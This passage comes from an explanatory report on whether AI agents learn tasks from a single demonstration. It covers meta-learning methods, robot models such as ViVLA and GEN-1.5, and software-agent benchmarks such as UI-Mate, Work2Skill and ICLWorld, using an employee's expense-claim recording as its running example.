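| Cheetah | One helped every model except o1-mini, but more than two made results worse. The best score was about half the expert's. |

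In a control experiment, the researchers gave each model a single demonstration and then tested it on the same episode. All but o1-mini did well. These models could therefore find and copy the right actions in a long record, and much of the difficulty came from acting in a situation that the record didn't contain. Testing a model on the same task it was shown would not measure this difficulty.

A model can recognise a task and still lack the skill to do it well. The language models of 2024 could discuss chess in detail, so they hardly needed hundreds of demonstration games to recognise it, yet they still couldn't choose good moves after seeing those games. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't say whether demonstrations are a poor way to convey such behaviour or whether the models had trouble using so much dense material.

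Nobody appears to have published a repeat of LMAct on 2026 models, so its scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do, and nobody has shown whether extra demonstrations still help as little. The nearest recent evidence concerns learning from play. Epoch AI, a research group, had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher, and the group found no evidence that learning during play had improved. Robot experiments with current models are mixed. In *JustRUA* (2026), GPT-6 agents copied a demonstrated way of passing an object between two arms. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved an agent's success rate by letting it look up parts of a demonstration video when it needed them.

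### Testing an agent with an invented convention

The expense portal would allow a direct test of whether an agent learns from a recording. For robots, Huang and colleagues propose first checking whether changing only the teaching produces the appropriate change in behaviour. The same check works for office software if the recording includes a convention that the model can't have met in training.

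Suppose the test's designer invents a rule for the form's "reference" field: the last word of the seller's name spelled backwards, followed by the day of the month. For a ride with Metro Cabs on 14 May, the employee types SBAC14 without explaining why. The agent then has to claim for a stay at Alder House on 23 June, where the rule gives ESUOH23. This value appears nowhere in the recording, so the agent can't get it by copying.

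| Reference on the hotel claim | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| ESUOH23 | The agent took the rule from the recording and applied it to new values |
| SBAC14 | It copied the recorded text |
| The hotel's invoice number | It recognised an expense claim and did what most offices do |
| ESUOH14 | It learned part of the rule and took the day to be fixed |
| None yet, because it asks the employee | It noticed the convention but couldn't determine the rule |

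For comparison, the designer should also run the agent without the recording, in which case it should almost never enter ESUOH23. If the employee records the taxi claim again and types 14CABS, the agent's hotel reference should change to 23HOUSE. The designer should also state the rule in words to a fresh copy of the agent. If the agent still gets it wrong, it has trouble carrying out the rule, as it did with chess, and the test can't measure learning. A few people should watch the recording too, because a rule they can't work out is an unfair test of the agent. One success could be a lucky choice among the rules that fit the recording, so the designer should repeat the test with, say, twenty rules drawn at random.

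A harder version resembles the reversed labels. The employee enters her 84-dollar fare with the digits reversed, as 48, so the agent should enter 216 for the 612-dollar hotel bill. If it enters 612, it may have missed the convention, or it may have noticed it and taken it for a mistake. Asking the agent afterwards how the company enters amounts would help to show which happened. On a real claim, the employee would probably want the agent to ask about the figure before submitting the form.

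An agent that passed every version would still be combining operations it already knew, such as reversing a word and reading a date. Huang and colleagues distinguish combining known relations from learning an unfamiliar rule, but that distinction is hard to apply to office work, where most new procedures are familiar steps in a new arrangement. It would be enough for the employee if the agent learned the arrangement from her recording.

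The agent may handle most of her claims well just by recognising a familiar task. It has to find the right portal, choose a category, copy a total and attach a receipt, and these steps are much the same from office to office. It can also fill in the number of nights, a field missing from the recording, because hotel claims are familiar.

An agent that relies on recognising familiar tasks will respond to a new procedure by carrying out the nearest one it knows. This mistake can be hard to see when only one step in thirty is unusual. If the agent put the hotel's invoice number in the reference field, the finished form would look normal to anyone who didn't know the company's rule.

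## Whether the ability has to be trained for

To use the employee's taxi recording, an agent has to match its current screen to a moment in the recording, work out what she was doing there, and apply that to the hotel claim. People hold two views about how a model gains this ability. The practice view is that a model learns to imitate from single demonstrations only by doing it many times in training. The emergence view is that the ability appears without such practice once a general model is large enough and has learned from enough varied data.

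A model may need practice with demonstrations because training changes its weights only in ways that tend to reduce its errors on the training data. In an ordinary collection of computer sessions, each session comes with an instruction, and the instruction and the screen are usually enough to predict the next click. Training on such a collection therefore does little to teach the model to use an earlier performance of the same task. The model could become very good at filing claims and still ignore a recording, or blindly copy the 84 from it. To prevent this, developers would have to build training examples in which the demonstration contains something the model can't find anywhere else.

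The argument that one-shot imitation can emerge without special training is that ordinary data already contain many examples of a task being done and then repeated with small changes. A textbook works through one problem and then sets ten like it. Someone who packs a box on video usually packs the next one the same way. A model trained to predict what comes next will make fewer errors if it uses the first instance to predict the second, so this training also teaches imitation, even though nobody planned it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and it could still use the examples in its prompt. If actions work like text, separate training in imitation is unnecessary.

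If the ability has to be trained for, the employee's agent may handle only the kinds of procedure that its developers included in the training. If it doesn't, the agent should get better at learning from her with each new general model.

### Practice with pairs of demonstrations

Duan and colleagues designed the basic training exercise in 2017. It needs at least two demonstrations of every training task. In each round, the training program picks a task at random and gives the network one full demonstration, plus the situation at a single moment in a second demonstration of the same task. The network has to predict the action the demonstrator took at that moment. In an office version, the network would get the whole recording of one taxi claim and a single screen from another, and would have to predict the employee's next click.

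When the actions are separate choices, such as which button to press, the loss for one prediction is

L(θ) = −log π_θ(a | o, d),

where θ stands for the network's weights. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the network gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over many tasks.

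This is behavioural cloning with the demonstration d as an extra input. The network learns to imitate because the blocks on the table don't show which towers the demonstrator wanted to build, so over many tasks a network that ignored d would often build the wrong ones.

Duan and colleagues trained a network on 140 arrangements of blocks and kept 43 others for testing. A scripted program supplied 1,000 demonstrations of each training task, so the network practised on 140,000 demonstrations before it could learn a new task from one. It then did almost as well on new tasks as on practised ones. On tasks that took five stacking moves, it succeeded 65.4% of the time with practised arrangements and 64.3% with new ones, nearly matching the scripted program's 65.9% on the new ones.

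Most failures were errors in moving the arm, such as knocking a block off the table. At every level of difficulty, no more than 1.1% of attempts ended with a layout that conflicted with the demonstrated one. The true rate of misunderstanding could be higher, since the network has no chance to make a later mistake about the plan if the arm drops a block early. Still, training had evidently made the network better at interpreting a demonstration than at stacking blocks.

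The network also learned to use more of the demonstration than its goal. The last frame fully identifies the target arrangement, but a version given only that frame succeeded on 35.9% of attempts at new six-move tasks, compared with 50.6% for a version trained the same way but given the whole demonstration. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because the last frame doesn't show which block to stack first.

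A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that training alone may not be enough. A point had to move to whichever of several landmarks the demonstration had picked out. With ten landmarks, a plain recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, succeeded 91.9% of the time with demonstrations and starting positions from its training. It had partly memorised these, and succeeded only 50.5% of the time with new ones. A network that could attend to individual landmarks reached 85.9% with new ones. Today's language models have attention built in, so they avoid one obstacle that researchers had to design around in 2017.

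### Learning from one weight update

A network can train briefly on the demonstration instead of taking it as an input. In *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017) prepared a network so that a single update would be enough to learn a new task. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training a system to learn. Duan and colleagues' exercise is another.

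Write L(θ; d) for the error that a network with weights θ makes when it predicts the actions in demonstration d. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which this error rises fastest, so the network takes one step the other way:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ; d),

where η sets the size of the step. An ordinary network would hardly improve after one such step. Finn and colleagues therefore chose the starting weights θ to make the step as useful as possible, measuring the result on a second demonstration d′ of the same task:

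minimise over θ the sum, over all training tasks, of L(θ′; d′).

In a simple example, a network has a single weight θ, and its action is to move an arm θ centimetres. The demonstrator moves the arm 3 centimetres in one task and 7 in the other, and the error is the squared difference between the network's distance and the demonstrator's. With η = 0.25, one step takes θ halfway to the demonstrated distance. If θ starts at 3, it ends at 3 for the first task and 5 for the second, with errors of 0 and 4. If it starts at 5, it ends at 4 and 6, with an error of 1 on each task. The total error falls from 4 to 2, so meta-learning moves the start towards 5, although 5 is right for neither task. A real network has many weights, and training can search for a start from which one step does much more than this.

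Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot that had to put a held object into one of three containers. A demonstration showed which container to use, with the containers in different positions than in the test. After training on about 1,300 demonstrations with roughly 100 objects, the robot put objects not used in training into the right container 90% of the time. A recurrent network that took the demonstration as input, like Duan and colleagues' system, succeeded 25% of the time and chose containers arbitrarily.

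The size of that gap reflects the amount of training more than the difference between the two methods. Finn and colleagues attribute the low score to the small training set, and Duan and colleagues had used far more demonstrations. In a simulated pushing test with 9,200 training demonstrations, the scores were closer, at 86% and 78%. Both methods also trained on tasks very similar to their test tasks. The placing robot encountered new cups and bowls, but its task was always to put something into a container.

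### Blocking the shortcuts

Developers have since replaced the small network in these systems with a large pretrained model, but they still use pairs of demonstrations. This creates new problems, because the model has learned so much in pretraining that it can often predict an action without using the demonstration properly.

*See Once, Then Act* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ViVLA, a robot model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which reads text, images and video. ViVLA takes a video of a person or another robot performing a task, a camera view of its own surroundings and an instruction, and predicts movements for its own arm. Its training set has 892,911 pairs of demonstrations.

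Few people have filmed the same task once by hand and once with a robot, so the team made its own pairs. It recorded 7,421 videos of people handling objects, reconstructed the scenes in three dimensions and rendered a robot arm making equivalent movements. By varying the camera angle, lighting and background, it produced 89,736 pairs, about a tenth of the total. It got the rest by pairing recordings from existing data sets that had nearly identical written instructions. One data set, Language Table, supplied almost half of the total, so the pairs are less varied than their number suggests.

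A video also lacks a record of the actions in it, and a hand moves differently from a gripper. Chen and colleagues first trained a separate network to describe the change between two frames with a short code built from 16 possible symbols. To keep a code's meaning the same across scenes, they applied it to an unrelated image, generated the frame that should follow, and trained the network to recover the original code from that frame. A code for "move left" taken from a video of one robot should therefore also work on an image of another. They then trained ViVLA to predict both the codes for the demonstration and its own next movements, so it had to track what the demonstrator was doing.

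Models usually predict actions one at a time, and in training they are given the correct earlier actions. A model can often predict the next movement from those and learn little from the video. To block this further shortcut, ViVLA produces a whole series of actions at once. Chen and colleagues also hid up to half of the video's frames, and up to half of the remaining image patches, so that the model had to infer the task from partial evidence.

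The experiments used LIBERO, a simulated test with four groups of ten tasks. The model trained on eight tasks from each group, and the other two served as new tasks. On the longest tasks, producing the actions together instead of one by one raised success from 87% to 90% for practised tasks and from 35% to 51% for new ones. Hiding parts of the video raised success on new tasks from 46% to 51% but left it about the same on practised ones. These results support the practice view in one respect, because the design of the exercises mattered most when the model had to learn from the demonstration.

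Chen and colleagues also removed the video or the instruction in tests with a real robot and human demonstrators. Each figure is the success rate over ten attempts.

| Task | In training? | Video and instruction | Instruction only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a basket | Yes | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Stir in a tray | Yes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Stack a block | No | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Beat a drum | No | 60% | 10% | 60% |
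| Push a toy | No | 70% | 0% | 60% |

For the new tasks, ViVLA's average success falls from 70% to 13% without the video, so the demonstration provides information that the instruction doesn't. For the practised tasks, the video makes little difference.

These results can't show that training on pairs was necessary. Two general robot models, OpenVLA and UniVLA, succeeded on only 4% and 13% of attempts at new LIBERO tasks, compared with ViVLA's 65%, but they worked from written instructions and had no video to learn from. A fair test would compare ViVLA with a general model that gets the same video but was never trained on pairs.

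### Practising with the wrong recording

*UI-Mate* identifies a risk of the opposite shortcut. Its agent reads the recorded steps of its current subtask, and in training these steps nearly always matched what the agent should do next. The model could therefore learn to copy the next recorded step without looking at the screen. Such an agent would attach the taxi receipt to the hotel claim because the recording shows that step.

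The team therefore trained the agent on three kinds of example. In most, the demonstration agrees with the screen, and the agent should follow it. In others, some steps no longer fit, and the agent has to use the screenshot to correct them. This would happen if the portal had already filled in the date that the recording shows the employee typing. In the remaining examples, the demonstration is unrelated to the task, and the agent has to ignore it. An example would be a recording of a room booking attached to the hotel claim. Duan and colleagues' exercise could not teach the agent to ignore a demonstration, because it always paired a demonstration with the right task.

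Even in the matching examples, the team removed routine actions from the demonstration, such as scrolling, closing a pop-up or clicking on a field before typing, but the agent still had to produce them. After training, the agent gets the full list of actions, which the team found works better once the agent has learned to rely on the screen.

To collect the training sessions, the team had agents attempt tasks with a demonstration. They used a model to judge whether each subtask and the whole task had succeeded, and a simple rule to measure how closely the agent had kept to the demonstrated order. The rule is based on the longest series of subtasks that appears in the same order in the demonstration and the attempt. If the demonstration goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and the agent goes 1, 3, 2, 4, the longest series has three subtasks, so the score is 3/4. The team kept sessions that passed certain thresholds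 and repaired some of the others.

This training programme looks sensible for an office agent, but the best evidence on whether it is necessary comes from Kimi K2.6, a much larger general model from the Chinese company Moonshot that didn't have it. On ten long tasks, most of them steps in building a computer game, demonstrations raised Kimi's average score by 5.0 points, from 83.5 to 88.5. The same demonstrations raised *UI-Mate*'s average by 4.4 points.

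Kimi's gain favours the emergence view, with some reservations. Three of its five points came from a single map-making task, and Moonshot may have included similar exercises in its training. Most importantly, each demonstration showed the same task that the model then had to do, so the models rarely needed to decide which steps no longer applied. The comparison therefore hardly tests that skill, which the mismatched examples were meant to teach.

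### A robot model without imitation training

The boldest claim for the emergence view comes from the robotics company Generalist AI, which announced its model GEN-1.5 in August 2026. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* compares the model to a language model that reads one question with its answer and then answers a similar question. GEN-1.5 instead receives a recording of what a demonstrator sensed and did while performing a task, such as putting a marker into a cup. It infers the task from the recording and controls a robot to perform it.

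A demonstration lasts three to twelve seconds and goes into the model's 30-second input, according to IoT Tech News. It can come from a person wearing handheld grippers or from the robot's own earlier performance. The company says it used no meta-learning and did not change the network or add a training objective to encourage learning from examples. The model had simply trained for more than eight months on data from physical interaction.

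GMagazine reports that GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten manipulation tasks after one demonstration. After ten weight updates on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%. The higher figure isn't a one-shot result, because five minutes could hold 25 to 100 demonstrations of three to twelve seconds each. Finn and colleagues also relied on a very small amount of retraining, but they had devoted all the earlier training to preparing for it, whereas GEN-1.5 adapted quickly without that preparation.

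If the company's description is right, a robot model can use a single demonstration without deliberate practice in imitation, which counts against the strict form of the practice view. It is less clear what the 59% shows about learning. The tasks are simple and short, and eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports that the company describes the adaptation as closer to reminding the robot than to teaching it something entirely new. Reminding the robot would work only if it already knew the task, so the model may be using the demonstration to choose among skills it already has, as in the film-review example.

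To interpret the figure, it would help to know the success rate with no demonstration or with a demonstration of a different task, and the success rate on movements known to be absent from the training data. ViVLA's results show why these comparisons matter, since a 90% success rate on stirring would look like impressive imitation to anyone who didn't know that the robot could stir without the video.

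GEN-1.5 could also have practised without its developers intending it. People who collect robot data often repeat a short task many times. If the training data includes such repetitions, a 30-second stretch could contain three performances of a ten-second task. A model that had to predict the next movement would then learn to look back at the previous performance, which is very close to what Duan and colleagues deliberately trained their model to do. In that case, the practice view would be right that the model needs the exercise, though nobody would have to design it, as the emergence view holds.

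### General language models with a robot arm

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, offers a different test of the emergence view because it is not primarily a robot model. The results so far seem to conflict. In a September 2026 study, demonstrations gave no overall gain over a baseline of 22.9% in 340 matched episodes. In November, *JustRUA* found that the model copied a demonstrated two-arm handover that it never produced unaided.

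The September study tested whether demonstrations raise the overall score. With 340 episodes, a rate near 23% can easily shift by two points through chance, so the result is evidence against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a small one. In an average, losses in some episodes can also cancel out gains in others. *JustRUA* instead looked for a particular behaviour that was absent without the demonstration and appeared with it. This is better evidence that the demonstration changed what the model did, but one behaviour is little evidence of how often demonstrations help.

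So both results can be true. A model may understand from a demonstration that it should pass the object from one arm to the other, plan to do so, and then drop it. Duan and colleagues' network also combined a good plan with an unreliable arm. Such an attempt counts as a failure in a success rate, but would count as at least a partial success in a test of imitation.

The form of the demonstration may explain part of the difference from GEN-1.5. A GEN-1.5 prompt consists of the same kind of sensor readings and movements that the model trained on, so the model can continue them directly. A general language model has to translate what it sees into commands for an arm it has much less experience with. It could fail at this translation even if it had learned everything it needed from the demonstration.

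Performance also depends on how much of the demonstration the model sees at once. Bao and colleagues' robot agent did better when it could look up the relevant part of a demonstration video. *UI-Mate* reached a similar conclusion for software tasks, where a model that saw the whole demonstration could lose track of its progress and follow steps from a later stage. Some apparent failures to imitate may therefore be failures to find the relevant part of a long recording. Developers can fix those by changing what the model sees, without training it to imitate. But a person or another program then has to select the relevant part, which is some of the work that the model should do itself according to the emergence view.

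### An experiment to separate the views

ViVLA is good evidence that training a model for one-shot imitation works, and Kimi and GEN-1.5 are moderate evidence that such training isn't always necessary. The September study suggests that general ability doesn't reliably improve results on a robot. None of these results settles whether the ability has to be trained for, because the systems differ in size, data, tasks and the form of the demonstration. Outsiders also can't easily tell what commercial models were trained on.

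A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one general model on the same recordings of office procedures for the same number of updates. The first copy would see the recordings in pairs, with one as the demonstration for the other, and the second would see each one by itself. Giving the second copy randomly matched pairs would be a mistake, because that would train it to ignore demonstrations.

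The researchers would then test both copies and the original model on procedures that contain invented conventions, like the reference code made from a seller's name. Each model would attempt every procedure with the right recording, with an unrelated recording and with none. The important figure is the gain from the right recording over no recording, since practice with office software could raise all the scores without improving imitation. Results with the unrelated recording would show whether a model ignores a recording that doesn't apply to the task.

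Training on pairs would matter for this kind of model if the copy trained that way gained much more from the right recording than the other copy did, and would be unnecessary if both gained equally. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the difference shrinks as models grow, as it should if the ability emerges with scale.

That would still leave open whether the original model had practised by accident. To find out, researchers would have to train smaller models from scratch on two versions of the same data. One version would keep repeated performances of a task next to each other, and the other would space them so far apart that no two ever appeared in the model's input together. If only the models trained on the first version could use a demonstration, ordinary training must have supplied the practice. If both could, the ability would have developed without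 it.

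## Repeating the shown task and doing a different one

How much a recording helps depends on how much the next task differs from the recorded one. The employee could ask the agent to repeat the same taxi claim from the same starting screen. She would never need this, but it is the easiest case to test. She could also ask for another taxi claim with a new amount, date and receipt. The hotel claim differs more because it includes things she didn't show, such as the field for nights and the manager's approval. If her company moved to a different expense portal, the agent would have to adapt her procedure to an application she had never recorded.

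Two more experiments add points to this scale. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on software tasks with invented rules. *LearnAct* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave phone agents demonstrations of related tasks in the same app.

| Degree of transfer | Experiments in software |
|---|---|
| Same task and state | *UI-Mate*, 73 tasks; *Work2Skill*, 350 tasks; *ICLWorld*, 13 tasks |
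| New values | *Work2Skill*, 64 altered tasks; Zhang and colleagues, 361 tasks; *LearnAct*; *ICLWorld*, 110 tasks |
| New branch | None that isolates it, though some of the altered tasks include one |
| New application | *ICLWorld*, 37 tasks |

### The same task again

*UI-Mate* tests the 27-billion-parameter version of its agent with and without a demonstration of the test task, keeping the instruction, starting state, step limit and checking program the same. Strict success counts only attempts that meet every requirement. The progress score gives partial credit for each checkpoint an attempt satisfies.

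| Test tasks | Measure | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 office tasks | Strict success | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| 33 office tasks | Progress score | 67.9 | 81.1 |
| 30 desktop tasks | Average score | 40.3 | 65.8 |
| 10 very long tasks | Average score | 76.8 | 81.2 |

In the office tasks, which each involved three to five applications, the agent succeeded in 35 of 99 attempts with a demonstration and 17 without one. It also worked for longer with a demonstration, averaging 216 steps instead of 173, because without one it often stopped partway. In one task, it had to sort six emails from potential customers and follow up the promising ones. Without a demonstration, it sorted all six correctly, followed up one of the two "Hot" leads and declared the task finished. With a demonstration, it dealt with both leads more completely, and its average progress score rose from 53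 to 98.

A stronger agent produced these 33 demonstrations by doing the tasks, and people then removed its mistakes and detours, so an employee's recording would be messier. The stronger agent had also succeeded without a demonstration, so the request and the screens must have contained enough information to do the task. The demonstrations therefore mainly helped the weaker agent carry out the work, such as keeping track of the second lead. These results provide little evidence about whether a demonstration can convey a preference that the user left out of the request.

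The 30 desktop tasks come from OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of general computer use. The team picked tasks that its agent had failed and a stronger agent could solve, which makes a large gain from demonstrations more likely. Some of those failures were bad luck, since the agent solved six of the 30 tasks every time when the team ran each task five more times without a demonstration. The agent scores 77.0% on the full test, so demonstrations could add at most 23 points to that score.

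*Work2Skill* gives a better idea of the usual gain because its 286 tasks from the same test weren't chosen for being hard. Skills written from human recordings raised strict success from 71.0% to 78.7% for GPT-5.5, from 78.0% to 79.4% for Opus 4.8, and by 4 to 6 points for two smaller Qwen models. These gains are much smaller than the 25 points in *UI-Mate*, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters a great deal, although the agents also differed.

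The average for the desktop tasks also hides large effects in both directions. Four tasks went from no successes in five attempts to five, while four others got worse, including one that fell from five successes to none. *UI-Mate* suggests that the agent sometimes misapplied the demonstrated procedure, or that the procedure may have conflicted with what was on the screen. If the employee's agent already files taxi claims reliably, a recording could make it less reliable, so she should compare the results with and without one.

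On the ten very long tasks, three scores rose by 11 to 19 points and the others changed by less than five. The written instructions for these tasks already specified most of the settings to enter, which left less for a demonstration to add. The team also supplied relevant online tutorials with the demonstrations, so the tutorials may account for some of the gains.

### New values in the same application

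To test transfer, *Work2Skill* paired each of its 64 office and everyday tasks with an altered version in the same application that had different names, values or constraints. For example, the altered version of a flight booking had a new destination, date and seat preference. Four models then attempted the altered tasks using the unrevised skills written for the original ones.

| Model | Strict success on demonstrated tasks | Gain in points | Strict success on altered tasks | Gain in points |
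|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% → 48.4% | 25.0 | 37.5% → 46.9% | 9.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 42.2% → 50.0% | 7.8 | 45.3% → 54.7% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 9.4% → 20.3% | 10.9 | 12.5% → 21.9% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.3% → 12.5% | 6.3 | 6.3% → 12.5% | 6.3 |

GPT-5.5's gain shrank by more than half on the altered tasks because it completed more of them without a skill, not because the skills transferred poorly. Without a skill, it completed 15 demonstrated tasks and 24 altered ones. With a skill, it completed 31 and 30. Its average score without a skill was nearly the same on both sets, at 74.7 and 73.5 out of 100. The demonstrated tasks may therefore have included more near misses, in which GPT-5.5 did most of the work but missed one requirement, and a skill can easily turn a near miss into a success.

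On the altered tasks, the gain was smaller for some models, unchanged for the smaller Qwen model, and slightly larger for Opus 4.8. With 64 tasks, each task is worth 1.6 points, so the small differences aren't meaningful. The table is reasonable evidence that a written skill keeps much of its value when the details of a task change within the same application.

Agents that work directly from a video can have much more trouble with new values. Liu and colleagues built their own web applications and desktop, and invented rules that nobody could guess from the request. A person recorded a demonstration of each rule without explaining it. In one task, the agent has to tidy three song titles, and only the recording shows that the last letter of each title should be the capital.

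On 13 easy tasks, the researchers tested models on an exact repeat of the task shown and on a new instance of it, such as one with a different set of songs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 13 repeats and 12 new instances, and GPT-6 Astra solved 13 and 11. Four weaker models averaged 84.6% on the repeats and 46.2% on the new instances. Qwen3.8-Max matched Opus 5.5 on the repeats, solving all 13, but solved only 9 new instances. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 9 repeats and 2 new instances.

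When the researchers stated the rules in writing, the average for the six models was nearly the same on repeats and new instances. This fits the *Work2Skill* result, where the agents also received text from which a model had already removed many of the recorded details. Weaker agents seem to struggle mainly with finding the general rule in the recording, and much less with applying a written rule to new values. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so this is only a likely explanation.

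Zhang and colleagues also changed the task between the demonstration and the test of their agent, ShowUI-Aloha. In one case, the demonstration showed someone copying a single file called "pikachu", and the test was to copy all files with a certain ending while keeping their folder structure. This change goes somewhat beyond giving the same task new values. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 217 of 361 desktop tasks (60.1%) in one attempt each.

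Zhang and colleagues warn that this figure is "not directly comparable" with the 56.4% that the best of several agents scored without demonstrations. Those agents used different models, worked under different conditions and could earn partial credit. Stronger evidence comes from a smaller test on 30 of the tasks, in which the same system succeeded 19 times with the demonstration and 11 times without it. Demonstrations probably helped this agent a good deal, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a current model would succeed more often without them.

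### What a related demonstration teaches on a phone

In *LearnAct*, the recorded and tested tasks differ more. One recording shows someone checking the temperature in the living room and then adjusting the windows and air conditioner. The test is to check the humidity in the bedroom and adjust the humidifier and windows. For each test, the system searches a library for the recording with the most similar instruction.

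In 101 tasks on a simulated phone, one such recording raised the success rate from 9.9% to 21.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 18.1% to 32.8% for UI-TARS-7B and from 47.6% to 56.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute success rates are out of date. The gains are still useful evidence because each model was compared with itself without the recording and had to finish whole tasks.

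Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test on stored screens from nine apps, measuring how often the agent's next action matched the action a person had taken.

| Model | No recording | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5% | 57.5% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 77.5% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 82.1% |

Most of the gain came from the first recording. An agent scores higher on this measure for taking the same route as the person, even where another route would have worked, so part of the gain may come from learning how the people who made the recordings liked to move around an app.

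The choice of recording mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a random recording from the right app, it matched 41.6% of actions, about two thirds of the gain from 19.3% to 51.7%. Much of the gain therefore came from some familiarity with the app or with the expected form of the answers. Similarly, a recording of the employee booking a meeting room in her company's portal might help an agent file a claim there, but it would contain nothing about approvers.

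Gains were smaller when both the screens and the actions differed from those in the recording. With one recording, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 23.2 points when both were similar and 15.6 when both differed. UI-TARS-7B gained 6.6 and 2.8 points, respectively.

### Unrecorded branches and unfamiliar applications

The 45 human recordings in *UI-Mate* could show how well an agent handles a related task that requires different steps. The team has tried only ten of them, in a pilot it judged too unstable to report as a main result. In that pilot, demonstrations helped overall when the team repeated part of the recorded workflow to match the number of items in the new task. If the employee had recorded one claim and now had three receipts, someone would have to repeat the claim-filing steps for each receipt before giving the workflow to the agent. But noticing that there are three receipts is a large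 part of what the agent should do itself.

*ICLWorld* provides some indirect evidence. In its harder tasks, the recording shows only how to apply the invented rule, and the agent has to work out the rest of a longer job from the request. With a recording, Opus 5.5 completed 86.5% of the medium tasks and 64.9% of the hard ones, which run across several applications. GPT-6 Astra completed 81.1% and 62.2%. None of the other four models exceeded 19% on the medium tasks or 9% on the hard ones. The strongest agents can evidently work out many ordinary steps that the recording doesn't show, such as entering the number of nights on a hotel claim. But these recordings did show the invented rule, whereas the employee's taxi recording doesn't contain the 500-dollar rule.

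The same experiment has the clearest evidence on new applications. Liu and colleagues built a counterpart for each application, with the same functions but a different layout, menus and visual style. On 37 tasks with video demonstrations, Opus 5.5 solved 78.4% of new instances in the original application and 81.1% in the counterpart, while GPT-6 Astra solved 75.7% and 73.0%. Some weaker models did better in the counterpart, probably because it was easier to navigate. A new layout therefore seems to be a minor obstacle for current leading models as long as the rule stays the same. A real change of expense portal would be harder if the new one also divided the work differently, for example by requiring a cost centre before the amount.

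### Skills written by one model and used by another

A company might have an expensive model write a skill once and a cheaper one use it every day. *Work2Skill* tested this by exchanging skills between GPT-5.5 and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 64 demonstrated tasks.

| Model doing the task | No skill | Skill by Qwen3.5 9B | Skill by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 tasks completed | 8 | 9 |
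| GPT-5.5 | 15 tasks completed | 25 | 31 |

Each model could use the other's skills, but the small model completed only one more task with GPT-5.5's better-written instructions than with its own. It still failed 55 of the 64 tasks, presumably because it couldn't carry out the steps or keep track of them.

GPT-5.5 completed ten more tasks with the small model's skills than with none, but its average score hardly rose. Perhaps the skills mostly helped it meet one missing requirement on tasks it had nearly completed without them. They may also have caused errors on other tasks. For the expense claim, saving money on the agent that writes the skill would not be worthwhile, since it writes the skill only once. A cheaper agent could then use the skill, but only if it can already handle web forms.

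### Whether stronger models will need demonstrations

Several of these results show that switching to a better model can achieve more than recording a demonstration. If the better model can do the task unaided, recording it is wasted effort. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 71% of the 100 office tasks in the *UI-Mate* tests from the instruction alone, while *UI-Mate* completed 41%. In *Work2Skill*, Opus 4.8 without a skill completed more than three times as many of the demonstrated tasks as the small Qwen model did with one.

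Gains also shrank for stronger models in some tests but not in others. In *LearnAct*, a single recording added 32.4 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.0 for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the altered *Work2Skill* tasks, Opus 4.8 gained more than the smallest model did, and on the ten very long tasks, the much larger Kimi K2.6 gained slightly more than *UI-Mate*.

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate two reasons for failure. An agent may lack the ability to do what the user wants, or it may lack the information about what she wants. Let q be the probability that it knows what she wants, and c the probability that it can do it once it knows. Its chance of success, leaving lucky accidents aside, is then

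success = q × c.

Suppose a company's reference code could follow any of four equally plausible conventions, and neither the request nor the screen shows which. Without a recording, the agent's chance of choosing the right convention, q, is 0.25. Assume that a clear recording raises q to 1. Let c be the agent's chance of completing the task once it has the right convention. The recording raises a weak agent's success rate (c = 0.4) from 10% to 40%, a gain of 30 percentage points, and a strong agent's (c = 0.9) from 22.5% to 90%, a gain of 67.5 points. Without knowing the convention, even an agent with c = 1 would succeed only 25% of the time.

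If the request fully specifies the task, q is already 1, and a recording can help only by raising c, for instance by showing which menu contains a setting. It might raise c from 0.4 to 0.6 for the weak agent, but the strong agent can gain at most 0.1, so this benefit disappears as models improve.

The office and desktop tests in *UI-Mate* are mostly of this second kind, since a stronger agent could do the tasks without a demonstration. Some failures of ability remain even with one. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent confused similar icons and selected slightly too much or too little text. A better model could fix these errors, but probably not a better recording.

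*ICLWorld* tests missing information directly, because its rules appear only in the demonstration or the written description. It tested three models on 37 software tasks with no rule, with a written rule, and with a video.

| Model | No rule | Written rule | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.1% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7% | 24.3% | 8.1% |

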